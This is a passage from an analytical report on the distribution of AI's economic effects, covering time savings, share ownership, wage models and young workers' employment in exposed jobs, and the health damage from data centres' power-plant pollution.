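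AI use is spreading to lower-paid work. The average American wage for the kind of work done in AI conversations fell from about $82,000 in January 2025 to $78,000 in February 2026, as programming lost share to education, sales and office tasks. The concentration index fell in 43 of 81 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 23 in the previous three months.

The value of time saved is also larger in high-income countries, at 4.2% of GDP, than in middle-income (0.6%) or low-income ones (0.1%). High-income countries account for 96% of the total value. Fan and Nguyen find that a country's regulatory readiness for AI predicts its gains better than its income does, but the two are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. Concentration fell faster in countries where English is an official language. Fan and Nguyen suggest that models learn more about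 these countries' laws, schools and businesses from English training documents.

### What the time savings leave out

Claude itself estimated the hours saved. When Fan and Nguyen recalculate the total using the ends of Claude's stated margins of error, it ranges only from $2.5 trillion to $2.9 trillion. This test accounts for random errors, but if Claude consistently overestimates how long people take without it, the total is too high.

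The gains may be somewhat less concentrated among high earners than the index suggests, because the data record the kind of task and not who asked for it. For example, the method values help with coursework at the wages of education workers, though many of the users are presumably students. Similarly, if a cleaner asks Claude to explain her lease, the time she saves is counted under legal work. Some of the gains attributed to professionals therefore probably go to people who couldn't have afforded to hire one.

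A comparison with the consumer survey suggests that the total is too high as a measure of benefit. If the United States gains the high-income average of 4.2% of GDP, it gains around $1.3 trillion a year, or $11,000 for each of its 115 million users. Those users valued AI at about $1,500 a year on average. Some difference is expected, because employers keep some of the time their workers save and the survey capped values at $500 a month. But a sevenfold gap probably also means that many of the hours counted as saved would never have been spent without AI, such as hours writing a program that otherwise wouldn't have been written.

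Fan and Nguyen do not determine whether workers or employers keep the gains, and they do not count lost jobs or changes in pay, which the next section covers. They also cite a survey of firms in four rich countries, in which most firms reported that AI had so far had no measurable effect on productivity or employment.

### Who uses AI, and where

Independent surveys also find that AI use at work rises steeply with education, which is a rough guide to income. The US Federal Reserve's household survey of October 2025, which covered AI use at work for the first time, found that one in four workers had used generative AI on the job. The Washington Times (2026) reported that workers with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to have done so as those with a high school diploma. Use outside work is more widespread, and over half of adults under 65 use generative AI for some purpose.

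AI companies' records show where users are but not what they earn. Anthropic's *Economic Index* divides each state's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. In the September 2025 edition, Washington, D.C., had the highest ratio, at 3.82, followed by Utah at 3.78. A state's mix of jobs explains much of its Claude use, a finding Anthropic repeated in January 2026, but the states with the highest use were not the ones where programming dominates.

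The gaps between states are closing slowly. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the ten states with the highest use per person accounted for 38% of total use after adjusting for population, down from 40% in its previous report. If use were even, they would account for about 20%. These figures cover only one company's customers, who have tended to include unusually many programmers.

### Who owns the companies

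Ownership is much more concentrated than use. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* estimate that in the second quarter of 2026, the wealthiest tenth of U.S. households owned 88% of the shares and mutual funds that households hold outside pensions and retirement accounts (Liverance, 2026, *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead*). The next four tenths owned 11% and the bottom half 0.6%. The top 1% alone owned about half (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*).

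If AI companies' shares are spread in the same way, a $100 rise in their value adds about $88 to the wealth of the top tenth and 60 cents to that of the bottom half. The bottom half contains five times as many households, so the average household in the top tenth gains more than 700 times as much as the average one in the bottom half.

The 60 cents is less certain than the $88. In the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* series, the bottom half's share was 1.1% in each of the previous four quarters. A drop to 0.6% in three months is too large to come from trading, so it probably reflects new survey data. At 1.1%, the bottom half would get $1.10 of the $100 and the ratio would be about 400. The top tenth's share would hardly change, at 87.3%, using the Federal Reserve's figure of 11.6% for the next four tenths.

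The split is probably even more unequal for young AI companies, because founders, early employees and venture capital funds own so much of them. Foreign investors own a large part of the American stock market, but the $100 doesn't include their gains.

Retirement accounts spread ownership only slightly further. Liverance puts the top tenth's portion at about 82% when shares in those accounts are included, so the other nine tenths of households would share $18 of the $100. About 56% of families own shares in any form, down from 58% in 2022, according to Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*. The other 44% gain nothing directly when share prices rise.

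These groups rank households by wealth, and the wealthy don't always have high incomes. Families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest age group in the United States (Rugaber, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*, 2026), and many of them live on pensions and savings. A rise in share prices also isn't income until the owner sells. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that income inequality fell slightly over those three years, while the median wealth of the richest tenth rose by 31% to $3.6 million, helped by the stock market. A study of AI based only on annual incomes would miss most of this gain.

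### When AI shares fall

Shareholders can also lose these gains. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell by 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Losses are divided in the same proportions as gains, so the top tenth bears about $88 of every $100 lost on shares outside retirement accounts. But Americans hold more of their wealth in shares than in earlier booms. Shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, up from about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

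People who have never chosen to buy shares in an AI company can still gain or lose from them through their retirement savings. About 55% of American families have money in the usual kinds of retirement account, with a median balance of $106,000 (Revell, 2026, *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans*). Suppose a family with that balance keeps 60% of it in a fund that tracks the whole stock market, and AI-related companies make up a third of the fund. If those companies lose a quarter of their value, the family loses $5,300, or 5% of its balance.

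A traditional pension works differently because the employer promises a fixed income. When the pension fund's shares fall, a retired teacher still receives the same monthly payment, and the school district or the state may have to make up the shortfall. Taxpayers can therefore gain or lose from AI shares that they don't own. About a third of working-age families have no retirement plan of any kind, according to Beren's *65.1% of Working-Age Families Have a Retirement Plan*, so they don't gain or lose from AI shares through one.

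### Does cheap access make the gains broad?

Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) point out in *AI Adoption and Inequality* that people who expect AI to widen inequality and those who expect it to narrow inequality are often thinking of different channels through which AI affects it. The same is true of the disagreement about who benefits from AI. Those who think the gains are broad usually mean the gains from using it. A student with no money can ask a free chatbot for the kind of help that used to require a tutor. The survey evidence supports this view, since among people who use AI equally often, income makes little difference to how much they value it.

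The best AI costs money, so income limits who can use it. *Artificial Intelligence for the few*, an essay from the newsletter aigovernanceforall, applies to AI subscriptions a United Nations standard for internet access, under which a service is affordable if it costs no more than 2% of income. A $20 monthly subscription then requires an income of $12,000 a year, and a $200 monthly subscription requires $120,000. By this test, only the top fifth of American earners can afford the $200 plan, and the bottom tenth can afford neither.

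The test is too strict as a measure of access because it treats people who use free versions as if they had no AI. Three-quarters of the users in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey had no paid subscription, and many of them still wanted money to give AI up. But the objection may become stronger, because long tasks with many steps use so much more electricity than short text requests that companies can't offer them free as easily, and these tasks are likely to save the most time.

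Differences in skill may also concentrate the gains. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports from Anthropic's data that experienced Claude users succeed more often than new ones and that the gap is growing. Newcomers can catch up if the gap comes from practice, but early users may already have been better at such work. AEI, a conservative research institute in Washington, concludes from several recent studies that the benefits are going to people who already have education, income and support at work.

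Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, has argued that gains at the top could still reach low-wage workers (Bove, 2026). If high earners spend some of their extra pay on restaurants, building work and childcare, demand for workers in those jobs rises. This is plausible, but it depends on high earners' wages rising, which none of the usage data can show.

Ownership is the strongest argument that the gains from AI are concentrated among wealthier households. Suppose the AI shares that American households hold outside retirement accounts rise in value by $1 trillion. With roughly 130 million households in the country, the average household in the top tenth would gain about $68,000, and the average household in the bottom half would gain about $90, or $170 on the Federal Reserve's earlier estimate. The median user's surplus of $137 is similar, but it comes every year for as long as AI stays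 cheap. A household in the bottom half therefore has more to gain from using AI than from owning it, while one in the top tenth can easily gain far more from owning it.

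## Which workers gain and which lose?

AI affects wages in several ways. Companies use it for tasks they previously paid people to do, which lowers demand for those workers. It helps other workers get more done in an hour, which may make them worth more to employers. It also makes some goods and services cheaper, so everyone's wages buy slightly more. People who leave a shrinking occupation look for work elsewhere, so AI can affect workers who have never used it. For example, a copywriter who retrains as an estate agent competes with existing estate agents. AI also creates jobs, including building data centres and doing data work abroad.

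Whether an occupation shrinks depends largely on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose AI lets translators finish twice as many pages an hour, and the price of a page halves. If clients then order three times as many pages, translators get 50% more hours of work. If clients order only 20% more, translators' hours fall by 40%.

In experiments, AI often helps the least experienced workers most. Marciniak describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who resolved 15% more problems an hour with an AI assistant. Newer and less skilled agents improved most, while the best agents gained little speed and sometimes did slightly worse work. But the study covered a single firm, so it cannot show what happens to wages or jobs in the whole economy. An employer whose new recruits become more productive can raise their pay, hire more of them or manage with fewer. Another study that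 Marciniak cites found that freelancers whose work AI could do lost both jobs and income after ChatGPT and the main image generators came out, even if they had strong records.

### Why the average wage can rise while some wages fall

If 10 translators in a workforce of 100 each lose $10,000 a year and the other 90 workers each gain $1,800, the average wage rises by $620. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, build a model of the whole economy in which this happens. They sort workers by their role in production and not by skill:

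- Replaceable workers, such as translators and routine programmers, do work that AI can also do. Some of them can help to build AI, for example by checking its output.
- AI builders, such as machine-learning engineers, are necessary for making AI but can also work in other industries.
- Other workers, such as nurses and teachers, neither compete with AI nor build it.

At first AI is so unproductive that it costs more than the workers it could replace, and nobody buys it. Once its productivity passes a threshold, companies start using AI alongside replaceable workers. The two are interchangeable, so no company will pay a worker more than the price of AI that does the same work. The wage of replaceable workers, R, therefore equals the price of AI. If AI companies compete with each other, that price also equals the cost of making AI, which in this model consists entirely of wages:

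price of AI = R^s × B^(1−s) ÷ (k × A)

Here B is the wage of AI builders, s is the share of AI's production cost that goes to replaceable workers, A is AI's productivity and k is a constant that depends only on s. Setting the price equal to R and rearranging gives

B ÷ R = (k × A)^(1 ÷ (1−s))

The ratio of the two groups' wages depends only on how productive AI is and on the mix of workers who make it. If s is one half, the exponent is 2, so a 50% rise in AI's productivity multiplies the ratio by 2.25.

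With the settings from Jackson and Kanik's main example, the formulas give these wages for three equal-sized groups of workers who all start at $60,000.

| AI's productivity (start of adoption = 1) | Replaceable workers | AI builders | Other workers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.5 | $39,000 | $88,000 | $63,000 | $63,000 |
| 1.73 | $33,000 | $99,000 | $66,000 | $66,000 |

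Nurses and teachers gain exactly in line with total output, because the economy is richer and still needs their work. AI builders gain much more, because AI companies and ordinary employers compete to hire them. Once AI's productivity reaches 1.73, AI does all the work that replaceable workers used to do outside the AI industry, and these workers all help to build AI instead. Their wage then rises with output too, but it does not return to $60,000 until AI is about ten times as productive as at the start. If replaceable workers cannot help to build AI at all, their wage keeps falling.

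The dollar amounts are only illustrations, and AI builders make up far less than a third of any real workforce. But Jackson and Kanik point out that the price of AI can hold down the wages of people who compete with it even if the AI industry employs few people. In their analysis, if AI helps to build AI, the early part of the transition stays the same, but the gap between builders and replaceable workers then never stops widening.

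### Retraining and taxes in the same model

In this model, retraining translators as engineers does not narrow the wage gap between the two jobs. Extra engineers hold down engineers' pay, which makes AI cheaper to build, and cheaper AI lowers the remaining translators' pay by the same proportion. Translators who manage to retrain still benefit because they move to the higher wage. The result applies only while companies use both AI and the workers it can replace, and a large enough change in the workforce could lead them to stop using both.

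Taxes can leave everybody better off because total output has grown. Jackson and Kanik show this with a simpler version of their model with only two groups. Suppose the groups are equally large, both start on $60,000, and only the builders make AI. When AI is four times as productive as at first, replaceable workers earn $30,000 and builders $120,000. A 25% tax on the builders brings the replaceable workers back to $60,000 and leaves the builders with $90,000. The tax never needs to be higher. When AI is sixteen times as productive, replaceable workers earn only $15,000, but builders earn $240,000, so a 19% tax is enough.

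A government that wants to share the gains equally has to keep raising the tax as productivity rises. With the same numbers, the rate is 37.5% at four times the starting productivity and 47% at sixteen times. So as AI improves, it may become easier to compensate people for a loss, but it becomes harder to maintain their share of the economy.

If one company sells all the AI, it charges more and companies adopt AI more slowly. Replaceable workers then lose less before taxes, but total output is also lower. At first, a tax on the monopolist's profits cannot cover these workers' lost wages, because wages fall at once while profits grow very slowly. In one of Jackson and Kanik's simulations, profits cover the lost wages only when AI is about six times as productive as at the start of adoption. Until then, the government also has to tax the builders. With suitable taxes, both groups of workers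 are better off under competition than under monopoly.

These results depend on some optimistic assumptions. People in the model work the same amount however heavily they are taxed, so redistribution doesn't reduce output. They change jobs immediately and at no cost, and everyone finds work, so AI can lower a translator's pay but can't leave her unemployed. Jackson and Kanik also leave out new kinds of work that AI might create, which could make the losses smaller. Their taxes are better read as evidence that the gains are large enough to compensate the losers than as rates for a government to adopt.

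### When the gains go to owners

In the competitive version of that model, all income is wages. Jackson and Kanik note that owners of scarce inputs to AI, such as chips, land and energy, would gain in much the same way as AI builders. In the model in Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's *Uneven Growth* (2022), automation increases demand for capital, meaning machines, software and buildings, and people supply more of it only if their savings earn a higher return. Part of the gain from automation therefore goes to people who already have wealth. If savings were available in any amount at an unchanged return, workers as a group would eventually receive the gain instead.

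A rise in the return on wealth from 5% to 6% gives a household with $2 million another $20,000 a year and a household with $5,000 another $50. If the poorer household's wages also stagnate, as can happen in Moll and colleagues' model, it gets almost nothing from growth. The researchers conclude that automation can explain part of the rise in income and wealth inequality, but their evidence comes from decades of earlier automation and is of little use for estimating how much generative AI has added to it.

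Wages can also rise while the labour share (the part of the economy's output that workers receive as pay and benefits) falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which AI has both effects, because output grows faster than pay. For example, if output per worker rises by 10% and pay by 6%, a labour share of 55% falls to 53%.

According to the newsletter Popular Information, the American labour share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. Scheid (2026) attributes the decline at least partly to AI. But his figures show that the share had averaged only 55.5% since the start of 2020, so most of the fall since 2000 probably came before companies used much generative AI. Gulf Daily News lists weaker unions and globalisation among the older causes.

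Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate the AI boom. The labour share also fell by nearly a percentage point in a single quarter, which is too fast for a technology that companies adopt over several years to be the main cause. AI may have contributed recently, for instance through chipmakers' profits, but the labour share alone can't show how much.

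### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on who is losing work comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. It ranks occupations by a published estimate of how much of their work language models could do, then divides them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

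Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

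Companies have mostly stopped hiring young people for these jobs rather than dismissing those they had. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, though the data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs. So far, the adjustment looks quite unlike Jackson and Kanik's model, in which everyone keeps working and the whole loss comes through lower wages. This may be because employers find it easier to leave a post unfilled than to cut someone's salary.

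Experiments in which AI helps beginners most seem to conflict with these findings, but an AI assistant that brings a beginner's work up to standard may also let an experienced colleague do without the beginner. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at knowledge that can be written down and taught, which is much of what a new graduate offers, than at what people learn from years of practice. They found some support for this idea, but the link with written-down knowledge is no longer statistically significant once they account for education.

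### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused this gap. Other changes at about the same time may have contributed. Interest rates started rising in March 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made it harder to train beginners. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer occupations. Accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes it, and accounting for remote work reduces it only to 15 points.

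Education makes a bigger difference. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap is only 9 points. Accounting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, and it is no longer statistically significant. If something else has damaged the job market for graduates, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, the smaller gap is the better guide to AI's effect. But if AI affects graduates because it can do what they learned at university, accounting for education removes part of AI's effect.

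Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, then fell by 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom. The remaining 17 came after late 2022, over more than three years, which is hard to explain as a return to normal.

National data show a much weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but disagree on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the government weights its survey may explain some of the difference. Firms in the payroll sample are also larger than average, so some of the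 young workers missing from it may have found jobs at small companies outside the sample.

The strongest sign that AI is involved comes from how people use it. The researchers used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment of people aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 points less. For workers over 40, the difference was less than 1 point. High interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but 19% is too high an estimate of its effect on young workers in exposed jobs nationally.

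Other researchers have found little effect on total employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three American studies from 2025 (Chandar; Eckhardt and Goldschlag; Gimbel and colleagues) that found no widespread decline in exposed jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard reached a similar conclusion for Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). These results are compatible with a large effect on young workers. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups at the start. Even if AI caused the entire 19% shortfall, it would have reduced total employment by only about 1%.

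Some studies question whether AI is the cause. Frank and colleagues (2026) found that conditions in occupations exposed to AI were getting worse before ChatGPT came out. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI and fewer junior hires in data from online professional profiles and job advertisements. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a very similar method to the payroll data, the link with AI remained, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in the data. Tucker (2026), using government records that cover far more employers, found a similar pattern by age and industry and only a small role for interest rates.

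### The missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US, described in Irwin and Brown (2026), *1m+ missing jobs*, gives a much bigger number. It estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which fits the payroll evidence.

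The 1.5 million shortfall depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. If annual growth in white-collar employment would have been 0.2 percentage points lower than before even without AI, the shortfall would be nearly a third smaller. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of it, according to the report. The figure therefore measures how weak white-collar hiring has been, and is not an estimate of jobs lost to AI.

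Their figures on job advertisements are better evidence about AI because they compare industries. In the year to June 2026, entry-level jobs' share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use a lot of AI, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. However, these industries differ from others in many ways, and companies may advertise posts that they don't fill. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject, since it runs retraining programmes and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) describes its launch.

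### Differences between regions

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen in every region of the United States, most of all in the West. In the payroll data, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21% in the West between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South.

The decline was also steepest, at about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, as one would expect if AI were the cause. However, many of these states have a lot of technology companies, which were cutting back for other reasons. The national gap remains when those companies are excluded, but the differences between states might not.

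The places that lose entry-level jobs may also be the ones that gain most from AI in other ways. A young programmer in Seattle who can't find a first job lives among some of the best-paid AI builders in the world, and an average for the city would combine her loss with their gains.

### Do low-paid workers lose the most?

AI-exposed occupations pay more than average, so the common claim that AI will hurt low-paid workers most is mostly wrong if it means that their jobs are the most exposed. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35% of workers are graduates. Jobs such as cleaning hotel rooms and repairing roofs are less exposed because language models can't do the physical work.

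A lot of work exposed to AI is badly paid. Bank tellers, receptionists, filing clerks and bookkeepers have relatively high exposure, and many have no degree. In occupations with few graduates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell in the most exposed jobs while it grew in the least exposed, and the gap extended to workers up to age 30. They suggest that experience may protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates. Women's occupations are more exposed than men's at every age, and employment has fallen more steeply for young women than for young men.

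Forecasts that include other kinds of automation give more support to the claim that low-paid workers stand to lose most. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. More than 70% of the decline in employment could be in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in offices, shops and transport. Only about one in seven of those workers could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential. These figures are projections of the combined effects of AI, other automation and broader economic changes, so they don't show what AI has done so far.

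The same percentage loss also does more harm to someone with less money. Suppose AI cuts the incomes of a receptionist earning $35,000 and a programmer earning $120,000 by 20%. The programmer loses $24,000 and the receptionist $7,000. With the distributional weights described earlier, at an e of 1.4 and a reference income of $80,000, the receptionist's loss counts as about $22,000 and the programmer's as about $14,000. The programmer is also more likely to have savings to live on while looking for work, and shares that may rise in value because of AI. Freelancers have less protection than either, since American unemployment insurance generally doesn't cover the self-employed.

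Young graduates are harder to assign to an income group. A 23-year-old who can't find her first office job is poor by this year's income but perhaps not by lifetime income. That depends on whether she has lost only a year or two of good pay or also the experience she needed to get a better job later, and the payroll records do not yet cover enough years to tell.

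## Who is harmed by the pollution from powering AI?

AI also harms people who neither use it nor compete with it for work. Much of the electricity for data centres comes from power plants that burn coal and gas. The carbon dioxide from these plants warms the whole planet for centuries, while the fine particles are already raising the death rate among people who live downwind. Carbon dioxide accounts for most of the damage in dollars, but the particles account for most of the difference in damage between American towns.

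### From electricity to deaths

Researchers have to estimate the extra deaths from a data centre's electricity in steps, because no doctor can tell that it caused a particular heart attack. They estimate how much electricity the data centre uses, what the power plants emit, where the wind carries the pollution, how many people breathe it, and how many more of them die. They then estimate what those deaths are worth in dollars.

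Suppose a data centre in Virginia has computers that can draw 100 megawatts, and the whole building needs 1.3 times as much power as its computers. If it runs at 55% of capacity on average, as Muller assumes, it uses

100 × 1.3 × 55% × 8,760 hours ≈ 626,000 megawatt-hours a year

Multiplying electricity use by the grid region's average emissions per megawatt-hour gives the tonnes of each pollutant. Power plants emit some particles directly, but many form later, when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides react in the air. These reactions take hours, so the wind may carry the gases far from the plant before the particles form.

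The link from PM2.5 to deaths is a formula:

extra deaths = population × death rate × (1 − e^(−β × ΔPM))

ΔPM is the increase in PM2.5 in micrograms per cubic metre, and β is how steeply the death rate rises as PM2.5 increases. Researchers estimate β from studies that follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier places. Muller applies the formula to each age group in each county, because older people die at higher rates and the same pollution therefore kills more of them.

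In a county of a million people where 1% die each year, an increase of 0.05 micrograms causes 3.2 extra deaths a year if β is 0.00639 and 5.7 if it is 0.01133. Both values come from respectable studies. At $10 million a death, the damage is $32 million or $57 million. For increases this small the formula is almost linear, so doubling the added pollution roughly doubles the extra deaths. The formula also has no safe level, so an extra 0.05 micrograms causes deaths in the calculation even in a county well below the national PM2.5 limit of 9 micrograms.

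Based on Muller's averages, the hypothetical data centre in Virginia would cause about $12 million in air pollution damage a year, which corresponds to 1.2 deaths. The same data centre would cause about 2.6 deaths a year if it were in Iowa and 0.5 if it were in Oregon.

### The air pollution models

Simulating the chemistry of a whole country's atmosphere takes a lot of computing, so most studies use simplified models. The EPA's model, COBRA, essentially uses a large table to look up how much a tonne of pollution from one place raises PM2.5 and ozone in each county. It then converts the increases into deaths, heart attacks, asthma symptoms and other illnesses, and puts a dollar value on each. The EPA intends COBRA for quick screening, and it cannot determine how a particular power plant affects a particular street.

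AP4, the model Muller uses, starts from an inventory of all American emissions, so it can compare the country's air with and without data centres. It works at the county level and counts only deaths. Muller explains that deaths account for the vast majority of the damage, and that adding illnesses risks counting someone twice if she goes to hospital with asthma and later dies of it.

InMAP divides the country into grid cells, which are smaller where more people live. It also accounts for the height at which pollution enters the air, since a plume that rises high spreads out before anyone breathes it. Both features make it better suited to following pollution from a single site.

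### What American data centres do in total

Muller's estimate of $24.6 billion for 2025 consists of $20.0 billion of climate damage and $4.6 billion of damage from air pollution. The range of $10 billion to $33 billion comes from changing one assumption at a time. Valuing carbon dioxide at $50 a tonne instead of $190 lowers the total to $9.9 billion, and assuming that data centres run at 75% of capacity raises it to $33.6 billion. Assuming a steeper link between PM2.5 and deaths more than doubles the damage from air pollution, which raises the total to $30.7 billion.

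In six of the ten states where data centres cause the most damage, the damage per megawatt-hour is larger than the average price that businesses pay for electricity. In Iowa, the damage is $152 and the price is $110. If a data centre there paid for its damage, its electricity costs would more than double.

Data centres in Virginia cause nearly 18% of the national damage, but the state has less than 3% of the data-processing industry's output. California has 37% of the output and causes 2% of the damage. This is probably partly because the industry's well-paid staff work in California while many of its servers run on Virginia's cheaper and dirtier electricity. Most of the damage from Virginia's data centres, as with North Dakota's, falls on people outside the state.

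"Data centres" in these figures include 121 cryptocurrency mines, which cause a quarter of the damage. Muller attributes 15% of the total damage, or $3.7 billion, to AI, and considers this small compared with even a modest boost to national output. If AI uses 40% of the electricity that doesn't go to cryptocurrency, as Our World in Data's figures suggest, its share would be about $7 billion. The data centres that companies were planning in late 2025 would add another $20.8 billion of damage a year, a third of it from Virginia. In Missouri, planned sites would do nine times as much damage as existing ones.

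Estimates of the carbon dioxide vary widely too. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) covers 403 of the largest sites and attributes 37 to 54 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to them over a year. At $190 a tonne, that is $7 billion to $10 billion in damage. Its figure of 545 grams per kilowatt-hour for their electricity, 48% above the national average, is probably too high. Only 54% of that electricity came from fossil fuels, so the fossil plants would have to emit about 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour, and only coal plants emit that much. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play* (2026) projects that demand from data centres could raise carbon dioxide from American power plants by 19% to 29% by 2035 without stronger clean energy policies. The organisation campaigns for such policies, but its projection shows how much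 emissions depend on what utilities build.

### Three estimates of the deaths

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) count only harm to health, not climate damage. They first published their paper as *The Unpaid Toll*, then revised it heavily in 2026 and retitled it *Health-Informed Computing*. Using COBRA, they estimate that American data centres caused 433 deaths and $6.7 billion of health costs in 2023. They project health costs of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion in 2028, depending on how fast data centres grow. The upper figure corresponds to about 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms a year.

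Newspapers and campaigners often quote the paper's first version, which put the 2023 cost at $5.6 billion and the deaths at 360. Those estimates mainly counted grid electricity, while the revision adds the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts. The first version also projected a cost of more than $20 billion for 2030, compared that with the harm from all of California's road traffic, and stressed that the worst-affected county suffered 200 times as much per household as the least affected. The revised paper still gives that ratio but emphasises that the worst-affected county suffers about seven times the national average, which is more informative. It also describes the national impact as "modest" and warns against using the results to argue for or against any particular project.

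The main weakness in the projections remains after the revision, because COBRA's figures for future emissions reflect the regulations in force in May 2018. Both the regulations and the power plants have changed since then.

*Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a third estimate, using a full model of atmospheric chemistry, GEOS-Chem, instead of a simplified one. It simulated which power plants ran to supply data centres in 2023 and where their pollution went, and estimated that the pollution caused 513 deaths from PM2.5 and another 137 from ozone. Data centres raised average PM2.5 by 0.02 to 0.08 micrograms per cubic metre, and by up to about 0.2 in the worst places.

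| Study | Year | Deaths | Cost of air pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muller | 2025 | about 460, at $10 million each | $4.6 billion |
| Han and colleagues | 2023 | 433 | $6.7 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | 650 | $6.5 billion, at $10 million each |

Most of the gap between Muller's $24.6 billion and Han and colleagues' $6.7 billion is climate damage, which only Muller includes. Without it, his figure is lower, even though it covers a later year and more electricity. The two estimates of deaths are close, but Han and colleagues' total is about $15 million per death, partly because it includes illness and probably also because COBRA uses a higher value for each death. Muller also assumes a weaker link between PM2.5 and deaths, and uses 2025 emissions data for the main pollutants.

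Chen and colleagues probably find more deaths because they look at the plants that increased their output to meet the extra demand, many of which burn coal. In the first version of Han and colleagues' paper, switching from average to marginal attribution also raised the estimate for 2023, from 360 deaths to 490.

Three methods therefore give estimates of roughly 400 to 700 deaths a year from all American data centres in the mid-2020s, though they rely on much of the same research on how PM2.5 affects death rates. Han and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate of 94,000 American deaths from outdoor air pollution in 2019, so data centres probably account for less than 1% of the total. AI accounted for only part of the data centres' share, especially in 2023.

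### Big cities, coal counties and rich suburbs

Muller finds the most damage in big cities, and Han and colleagues find the worst-affected households in rural Appalachia. Both are right, because Muller adds up the damage in each county while Han and colleagues divide it by the number of households. The first version of Han and colleagues' paper projected that in 2030 Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, would have the highest total, at $310 million. Divided among its roughly 2 million households, that is around $150 each, close to the national average of $144. The projection for Mason County, West Virginia, was $986 per household.

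Most of the $986 per household in Mason County is the value placed on a slightly higher risk of death, not a bill that anyone receives. At $10 million a life, it is equivalent to an extra risk of about 1 in 10,000 each year that someone in the household dies. The ten worst-affected counties were all in West Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania, and their household incomes were 12% to 38% below the national level. Many such places have no large data centre, and so collect no tax from one, but are near the coal plants that supply data centres elsewhere.

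Chen and colleagues also find the greatest harm in the Midwest and a "systematic mismatch" between the places that host data centres and the places where people die from the pollution. Coal is one reason the Midwest is harmed most. Another is ammonia, much of it from farms, which combines with power plants' exhaust to form particles. A tonne of nitrogen oxides can therefore do more harm over Midwestern fields than over a desert.

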